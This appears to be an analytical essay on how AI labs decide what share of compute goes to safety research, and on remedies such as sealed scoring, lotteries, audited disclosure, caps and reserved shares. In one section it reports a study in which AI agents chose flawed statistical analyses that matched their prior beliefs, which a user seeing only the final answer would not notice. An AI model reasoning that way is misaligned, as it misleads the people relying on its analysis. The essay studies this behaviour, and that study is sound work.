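| Busy | Moving compute costs twice as much (c = $2 billion) | 4% | 2% |
| Ineffective | Safety work achieves little (k = 3.9) | 4% | 2.6% |
| Effective | Safety work achieves a lot (k = 78) | 4% | 0.1% |

The last three labs have made no mistake. If their costs are also society's costs, 4% is the right share for them. The effective lab is the safest, because a small amount of work removes nearly all of its risk. A critic who saw only the 4% couldn't tell this lab from the one that misjudges the risk.

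Even if we knew c, k, p and D exactly, we could learn only the product of b and e from the safety share. A share of 4% implies that b × e is about 0.5, which fits b = 0.5 and e = 1, b = 1 and e = 0.5, or any pair in between with the same product. This is an *identification* problem, meaning that different causes produce the same data.

Gan's account of why labs race has the same weakness. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each takes into account only a third of the hazard its speed adds. They finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%. Gan attributes about 65% of that difference in risk to the contest for the prize.

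But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, so each lab counts a benefit of about 0.028. Impatience offsets only 0.0025 of this, so the contest has to offset the rest. If each lab perceived half the hazard, a contest less than half as strong would produce the same race. If each perceived 9% of it, the labs would race just as fast with no contest.

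### Data that could separate the causes

The share alone can't distinguish misjudgement from incentives. The most direct way to tell them apart is to ask the lab's staff how likely the accident is. If the share is 4% and the evidence supports a 3% chance of an accident, a sincere answer of 1.5% means that b is 0.5 and e is about 1. If staff sincerely say 3%, they judge the risk correctly, so b is 1 and e is about 0.5.

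Nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe, but a lab could collect staff forecasts of things that happen sooner, such as whether its next model will show a dangerous ability in testing. If staff gave such abilities a 20% chance of appearing on average and they appeared 40% of the time, b would be 0.5 for these questions. b could be quite different for catastrophes, which are harder to imagine and more upsetting to believe in. Staff would also need to answer anonymously.

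New evidence provides another test. Suppose a study convinces everyone that the risk is 3%. The lab that had misjudged the risk should raise its safety share from 4% to 11%, while the lab that counts only half the harm has learned nothing and should stay at 4%. A law that makes labs pay for all the harm should instead raise the second lab's share and leave the first lab's unchanged.

| Lab | Share now | After evidence settles the risk | After full liability |
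| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misjudges (b = 0.5, e = 1) | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Shifts the harm (b = 1, e = 0.5) | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Some of each (b = e = 0.71) | 4% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Busy (c = $2 billion) | 4% | 4% | 4% |

This works only if the evidence corrects the lab's estimate. If the actual risk doubles and a lab merely doubles its own estimate, its share rises by ln(2) ÷ 10, or about 7 points, whatever b and e were before, so all the labs in this table would react alike. Comparing a lab's responses to good and bad news can still be informative. A lab that raises its share by 2 points when its risk estimate should double, but cuts it by 7 when the estimate should halve, is probably more skeptical of bad news than of good news.

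These tests work only if forecasters are trying to be accurate and if liability changes what a lab pays for without changing what it believes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a set of goals and a way of pursuing them. They prove that even if we knew what someone would do in every possible situation, any goals could fit that behaviour if the person pursued them in a strange enough way. A lab that spends 4% on safety could have ordinary aims and pursue them sensibly, or it could want a catastrophe and be very bad at causing one.

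The second description is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't be rejected as needlessly complicated, because reversing both someone's goals and how she pursues them makes the description hardly any longer. People rule out such descriptions using shared ideas of what others want and which mistakes they make. Doing the same for AI labs is reasonable, but two people with different ideas about what executives want could look at all the same data and disagree about whether a lab is biased.

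The assumption about liability is the less reliable one, because a company that must pay for all the harm has a stronger motive to believe there won't be any. If full liability raised e from 0.5 to 1 but also lowered b from 1 to 0.7, the safety share would rise from 4% to only 7.4%, instead of 11%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a fixed minimum share, which would avoid this problem because it wouldn't depend on the lab's beliefs.

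### Adding limited attention

A lab can also misjudge the risk by adjusting its estimate too little when the risk changes. Suppose a lab starts with the right estimate but registers only 30% of any change in the logarithm of the risk, perhaps because its leaders read only a fraction of the relevant reports. When the risk doubles, the lab's estimate rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the safety share rises by 2 percentage points instead of 7.

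The error grows if the risk keeps rising. After three doublings, from 3% to 24%, the lab's estimate is only 5.6%, so b has fallen from 1 to 0.23. The lab spends 17% of its research compute on safety when it should spend 32%. If the risk fell instead, the same inattention would make the lab spend too much on safety. Inattention therefore favours capability only while models are becoming more dangerous.

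A slow reaction caused by inattention is hard to tell from scepticism, because a lab that thinks a worrying study is probably wrong should also move its safety share by only a couple of points. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the lab's leaders a short summary of the evidence. Inattentive leaders would revise their estimate a lot, while sceptics who had already read the study would hardly change theirs.

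### Adding noise

If the person who sets the safety share is equally likely to estimate the risk 2.7 times too high or 2.7 times too low, her errors cancel out on a logarithmic scale. In the reference lab, she will choose a share of 21% if she overestimates the risk and 1% if she underestimates it. Counting both the cost of moving compute and the expected harm, overestimating costs $37 million more than the right choice, and underestimating costs $72 million more. Underestimating is the more expensive error because the first few percentage points of safety work prevent the most harm.

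Averaging the estimates of four independent judges halves the typical error in the logarithm of the risk, so the shares would be around 6% or 16%. The average waste falls from about $54 million to $13 million.

Noise may be more harmful in a race. Suppose three labs make independent, unbiased estimates of the risk, with errors as large as this judge's, and the least worried lab sets the pace for all of them, as Polborn's result might suggest. The lowest of three such estimates is typically about 43% of the true risk. The industry would behave as though it had a strong bias toward underestimating the risk, even though the labs had no bias on average. Distinguishing noise from bias would require a separate estimate from each lab, since the pace of the race reflects only the lowest one.

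### What the small model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is rival labs. The cost c depends on what they do, and they may respond when one lab slows down. In Gan's three-lab race, if one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way to it. In an experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice in the round after a rival made one.

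A lab's leaders can also misjudge c. Structural biologists greatly overestimated their chance of being beaten to publication, and the leaders could make the same mistake about a competitor. If they think that falling behind would be twice as harmful as it really would be, they will choose a safety share of 4%, like the busy lab, but they will be wrong. Forecasts of accident risk wouldn't reveal this error, so researchers would also have to ask what the leaders expect their rivals to do.

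Leaders could also be wrong about k, and overestimating it could either raise or lower the safety share. Leaders who think safety work achieves almost nothing will spend little on it, but so will leaders who think a small amount solves the problem. With the other numbers unchanged, the share peaks at 11% when k is about 9 and falls on either side.

The model also includes only one decision, made at one moment. In reality, safety knowledge builds up over time, so the timing of the work matters, as Gan found. Some safety work speeds up capability research, so the lab gives up less by doing it, but the speedup may raise the risk.

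Finally, the people in a lab don't all share one value of b, the perceived-risk factor. The safety team may overrate the danger while the product team underrates it, and the safety share may depend mostly on which team persuades the chief executive. A single value of b can describe the outcome, but a lab that wanted to improve its decisions would need to know each team's estimate and how much influence it had.

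## What could improve allocation decisions, and what has been tested?

Averaging the teams' separate estimates would remove some of the noise in a lab's estimates, but not a shared bias or an incentive to accept the risk. Each remedy suits a particular fault, and researchers have tested only a few of the remedies. In this table, "tried" means that an organisation has used the remedy, but no comparison shows whether its decisions improved.

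| Remedy | Fault | Evidence so far | Chance of working in a lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores before discussion | Noise | Experimental support | Good |
| More judges | Noise | Experimental support | Good for releases, too slow for routine compute |
| Partial lottery | Noise | Tried | Fair for small experiments, none for releases |
| Every scientist passes on funding | Concentrated judgement | Proposal | Poor |
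| Stopping rules set in advance | Motivated reasoning | Tried | Fair |
| Reviewers with no stake | Motivated reasoning | Tried, with indirect experimental support | Fair |
| AI models as judges | Limited attention, human motives | Tested, with mixed results | Poor for now |
| Audited compute disclosure | Limited attention, incentives | Proposal | Fair |
| Reserved safety share | Incentives | Tried once, without an audit | Poor without an audit |

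### Scoring before discussion

Suppose five managers each estimate how many chips a project deserves, and each estimate is typically 20 chips too high or too low. If they write their numbers down before talking, the errors partly cancel and the average is typically off by about 9 chips (20 ÷ √5). If one manager speaks first and the other four move halfway towards her number, her error gets 60% of the weight and the average is typically off by nearly 13 chips, which is about as accurate as averaging two or three independent estimates.

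Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes a 2012 study in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the two panels' scores agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In another study, discussion moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often down than up. One possible reason to distrust discussion, according to the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, is that less experienced jury members may follow the experienced ones instead of arguing for their own choice. A meeting is still useful when somebody has misread a proposal, so it makes sense to hold one but keep the original scores.

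Adding reviewers costs less than it seems to. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the cost of a funding competition, while reviews and panels account for only 10%. Doubling the number of reviewers would therefore add about 10% to the total. Training existing reviewers seems less worthwhile, since the paper reports that it improves reviews little or not at all.

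A lab could easily collect ten sealed estimates before it releases a model. Doing the same for thousands of routine compute requests would be too slow, and random errors across those requests mostly cancel out anyway.

Some funders worry that averaging reviewers' scores leads them to reject projects that one reviewer loves. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one proposal, whatever the other reviewers think. Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that an AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, using later citations to judge which it should have accepted. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the best average scores would have beaten a random draw by 6.6 percentile points of citations, while choosing those with a single unusually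 keen reviewer would have done no better than the draw.

This also weakens the case for rewarding disagreement, since papers with widely spread scores didn't clearly do better than the draw either. But Wang ranked papers by disagreement alone and did not test adding a small bonus for disagreement to the average score, which the scientists studied by Carson and colleagues seemed to want. Average citations may also be the wrong measure, because golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs. A reviewer with only one ticket may also use it because of something her scores don't show.

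### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough, and the funder draws the winners at random from those that pass. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council among the funders that have used one. Supporters argue that chance already decides many grants. *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, quotes researchers who call the present system "a lottery without the benefits of randomness".

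The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022. About 60% of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. Most of the change therefore came from who applied rather than from the draw itself.

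Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the lottery scheme with the academy's fellowship schemes, which had no lottery. They estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, so the rise wasn't just a general trend. One aim of the lottery was to reduce the burden on assessors, but they now have several hundred more applications to check. In the 2025–26 round, the academy funded 19% of more than 1,200 applications, so most applicants did the work of applying without getting a grant.

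A German foundation for innovation in higher education avoids that problem by holding the draw before peer review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* explains that applicants send in at most 1,500 characters, and 500 of them are drawn to submit a full proposal for review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that this costs 68% less than ordinary review. Women's chance of success also rose by almost a quarter. But the draw is as likely to eliminate a strong idea as a weak one, because nobody has judged them yet.

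These findings mostly come from comparing one period with another, and they concern costs and applicants. Nobody yet knows whether lotteries lead to better or worse research, and the British Academy says three years was too short to find out.

The usual lottery design also lets a proposal that every reviewer gave a 9 lose to one that every reviewer gave a 6, if the threshold is 6. A funder can avoid this by funding the highest-scoring proposals outright and drawing lots only among those near the cutoff. Wang's results support keeping that group small, since average scores still predicted citations among papers the conference had rejected.

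After managers have scored every request for chips, an AI lab could draw lots among the borderline ones. Usually only the managers' favourites have results to compare. A draw could also give chips to requests with lower scores, so the lab might later learn whether those with higher scores had turned out better. Release decisions are too important to make this way.

### Letting every scientist give money away

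Lotteries still leave a small group deciding which proposals qualify. In *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science*, Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) propose a system with no such group and no proposals to write or review. Every scientist would get the same base amount each round and would have to give a fixed share of everything they received, such as half, to scientists with whom they have no ties.

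With a basic sum of $50,000, a scientist who receives $150,000 from others has $200,000, gives away $100,000 and keeps $100,000. A scientist who receives nothing from others gives away $25,000 and keeps $25,000. The first scientist therefore has four times as much say as the second in who gets funded next. Over time, the average scientist would receive $100,000 in total and keep half.

Researchers could save a lot of time. Bollen and colleagues cite an estimate that European researchers spent €1.4 billion worth of time on failed applications to a programme that distributed €5.5 billion. Their simulations suggest that if each researcher gave away half of their funding, funding would be about as unequal as it is now.

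The scheme relies on the wisdom of crowds, which requires people to judge independently. Bollen and colleagues suggest one version that would publish the totals after a first phase and then let people donate again, which encourages them to follow the crowd. Bollen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would reward salesmanship. Limited attention seems just as serious a problem, because donors can fund only people they have heard of. The scheme remains a proposal, and Bollen and colleagues ask for small trials first.

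A lab could give chip-hours to its researchers in the same way, but the result would depend heavily on whom it had hired. In the illustrative lab described earlier, safety researchers are 15% of research staff and get 5.9% of research compute. If everyone received an equal base amount of compute and gave half to colleagues in their own field, safety would get 15%, matching its share of staff, regardless of how much compute each field can use well.

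### Rules set in advance and judges with no stake

People who write down in advance which result would stop a project have less room to explain that result away, but still have some. Suppose a lab's rule is to delay a release if the model completes at least 20 of 50 hacking tasks. The model completes 22, but the team rechecks the tasks and finds that three of those 22 were badly set up and too easy. Excluding them lowers the score to 19, which is below the threshold for a delay.

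The three tasks may be faulty. But nobody would have looked for faults if the model had scored 17, and some of the tasks it failed may have been faulty too. A better rule would require the team to check all 50 tasks before the test, and would let only someone outside the team make exceptions afterwards, giving a written reason. The threshold also needs to be a number, and the people who choose it shouldn't already know roughly what the model will score.

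Advance rules have been popular, but they don't appear to have been very effective. The researchers who ran pilot trials in medicine didn't treat their rules as binding, and strict rules can also end the development of good drugs. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned a binding rule to some teams and compared their decisions with those of other teams, although a large drug company could run one.

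The evidence for using reviewers with no stake is somewhat better, though indirect. Kunda's caffeine experiment suggests that people with nothing at stake judge unwelcome research more fairly. Outsiders have also caught errors at AI labs, as METR did in Anthropic's staff survey.

Such reviewers are hard to find because outsiders to a subject may miss the faults, as Boudreau and colleagues suspected. The people who know a model best work for its developer, so a lab may have to choose between a reviewer who wants the model released and one who can't see its faults. A reviewer the lab pays also has a stake in being hired again.

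### Handing the judgement to AI models

AI models could help with both motivated reasoning and limited attention if their judgement were good enough, because they have no bonus or reputation to protect and can read every proposal. In *TASTE*, however, the best model matched experts' preferences between safety proposals only 60% of the time.

AI models can also be biased, even though they have no careers. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (August 2026) tested whether AI agents reach different conclusions from the same numbers when the labels change. When first asked to compare several claims, the four agents tested all judged alcohol much more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause throat cancer. Each agent then analysed 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure causes that cancer. The data were identical except for the exposure's name, which was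 alcohol, vaccination or "X".

The invented exposure was harmful, and an agent could find this by adjusting for differences between patients that existed beforehand. A flawed analysis also adjusted for clinic visits and medicines that came after the exposure, which hid much of the harm. Yang then built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless but the same flawed analysis made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent preferred the flawed analysis.

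| Agent | Real harm, "alcohol" | Real harm, "vaccine" | No harm, "alcohol" | No harm, "vaccine" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In both sets of records, Gemini and GLM used the flawed analysis more often when it produced the answer they already believed. Claude did so only when the harm was real. Claude also kept working longer after an unwelcome result, running an average of 4.5 further commands after correctly analysing the "vaccine", compared with 1.1 for "alcohol". Yang ran similar tests on election fraud and the outcome of possible wars, for 1,800 runs in total. Conclusions again tended to follow prior beliefs, but the signs of motivated reasoning were weaker.

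Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right. Yang argues that an agent merely using its background knowledge would favour the same method whichever way the data leaned. But someone with good reason to think vaccines are safe, like the optimist with the drug test, also has some reason to distrust a method that finds otherwise. The agents were still wrong to adjust for later clinic visits when answering this question. And a user who saw only the final answer wouldn't know that a prior belief had influenced it.

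Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the two versions of the task. With the original instructions, GLM found harm in 100% of the "alcohol" runs and 12% of the "vaccine" runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when Yang specified that the question was about the exposure's total effect, and to 46% when Yang also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. These results support fixing the method in advance, but only for one AI model, and more than half of the original gap remained.

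A lab could run the same test before letting a model judge safety evidence. It would give the model the same results more than once, describing them as coming from the lab's own system, a rival's or an unnamed one. If the verdict changed with the source, the model would be a poor judge. Averaging the answers of a hundred copies wouldn't help, because they would all share its prior beliefs.

### Publishing where the compute goes

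More accurate judgement won't change much if no senior leader reviews the safety budget, or if a competitor gains from every chip a lab gives up. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see was used as claimed and that the company has no other compute.

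Larsen and Dean turned this into a detailed plan in November 2026:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the log includes the chip-hours, the owner, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. It converts different kinds of chip into a common unit, estimates how much compute was idle, and uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.
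3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability work. It picks these at random, with bigger projects more likely to appear.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The random sample is a clever part of the plan because it can catch even small amounts of mislabelling. If 10% of the compute that a company reports as non-capability work is really capability work, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% for one report but over 99% across half a year of reports. This assumes that the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise capability work from them.

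Disclosure alone does not change how labs use their chips, so Larsen and Dean would also cap capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of all compute. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%, while other research rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

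Publication might still affect decisions without a cap. Managers tend to investigate figures that surprise them, and most labs have no regular figure for safety work. Larsen and Dean also expect executives to check their company's numbers carefully if a false report could bring legal trouble. A lab worried about rivals could slow down with more confidence if it could see that they had slowed down too. These effects are plausible but untested, because no company has yet published audited figures.

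Accuracy could be a problem. Larsen and Dean think the basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is tolerable for enforcing a cap on capability work, which now takes 64%, but too large for measuring a safety share of 4%.

### A quarter for safety

Reserving a share of compute for safety work would protect that work directly. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team, which reportedly never got the compute. Because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping the promise, the failure is stronger evidence against unaudited promises than against reserved shares.

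In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum writer ptd (2026) proposes that labs commit 25% of their compute to safety before their models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of the cost of building a plant. To set the 205 threshold, ptd compares the damage from the worst AI-enabled attack so far, estimated at $3–6 billion, with the damage from Chernobyl, estimated at $700 billion. ptd assumes that the danger doubles with every five points. Going from $5 billion to $700 billion takes about seven doublings, or about 36 points, which added to Astra's 169 gives 205.

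ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. A nuclear plant's safety costs reflect what regulators require of a mature technology, and they don't show what the next unit of compute would achieve in AI safety research. ptd's better argument is that a modest commitment with a clear trigger would set a precedent for stricter ones. Fixing a share early may also be cheap. Gan finds that committing before anyone knows how well safety research works costs little in his model, unless the safety work also advances capability.

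### Renaming work to meet a quota

That exception matters because work that advances both safety and capability is the easiest to relabel as safety work. For the illustrative lab, a 25% share of research compute would mean increasing safety from 4 units to 17. The lab could reach 14 by relabelling the 10 units that serve both purposes, without changing any experiments, and would then have to move only 3 more.

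A cap on capability work is harder to evade in this way if anything useful for capability counts towards it. The 10 units would then count towards the cap whatever the lab called them. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies adjust or reframe their projects to avoid it, and that experts can apply without much argument. They would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but say a regulator could drop either exemption if it proved too hard to police.

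Their approach could well lead a lab to abandon safety projects that also improve the model, because under a tight cap these projects compete with pure capability work for the same few chips. A cap also doesn't require a lab to use the freed compute for safety research. A regulator who wants more safety work may therefore need both a cap with a broad definition of capability and a minimum share for safety work, narrowly defined. Work that falls between the two definitions would count only against the cap.

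Companies could also move the work instead of renaming it. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and let a state agency set a minimum for safety. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, describe several ways around it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Developers could do their research with smaller models that the bill exempts, leave some of it to start-ups, or choose the method of counting operations that makes their research share look lowest. Independent checks of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

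One alternative is a deployment lag, which makes a lab wait some months before using a new model for its own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), rates caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and describes a combination of the two as ideal. A lag depends less on what a lab calls its projects, but auditors would still need to know which models were running on which chips. A lag also does not raise the share of resources that goes to safety work.

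Larsen and Dean note that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. A researcher who wants her experiment to run will find it easy to believe that it is mainly about safety, so the people who sort the projects should have no stake in them. An auditor could test for this by taking project descriptions from before and after a quota began, removing the dates and labels, and asking outside experts to sort them. If the lab's reported safety share had risen from 6% to 25% but the experts' figure had risen only from 6% to 9%, most of the reported increase would be due to relabelling.
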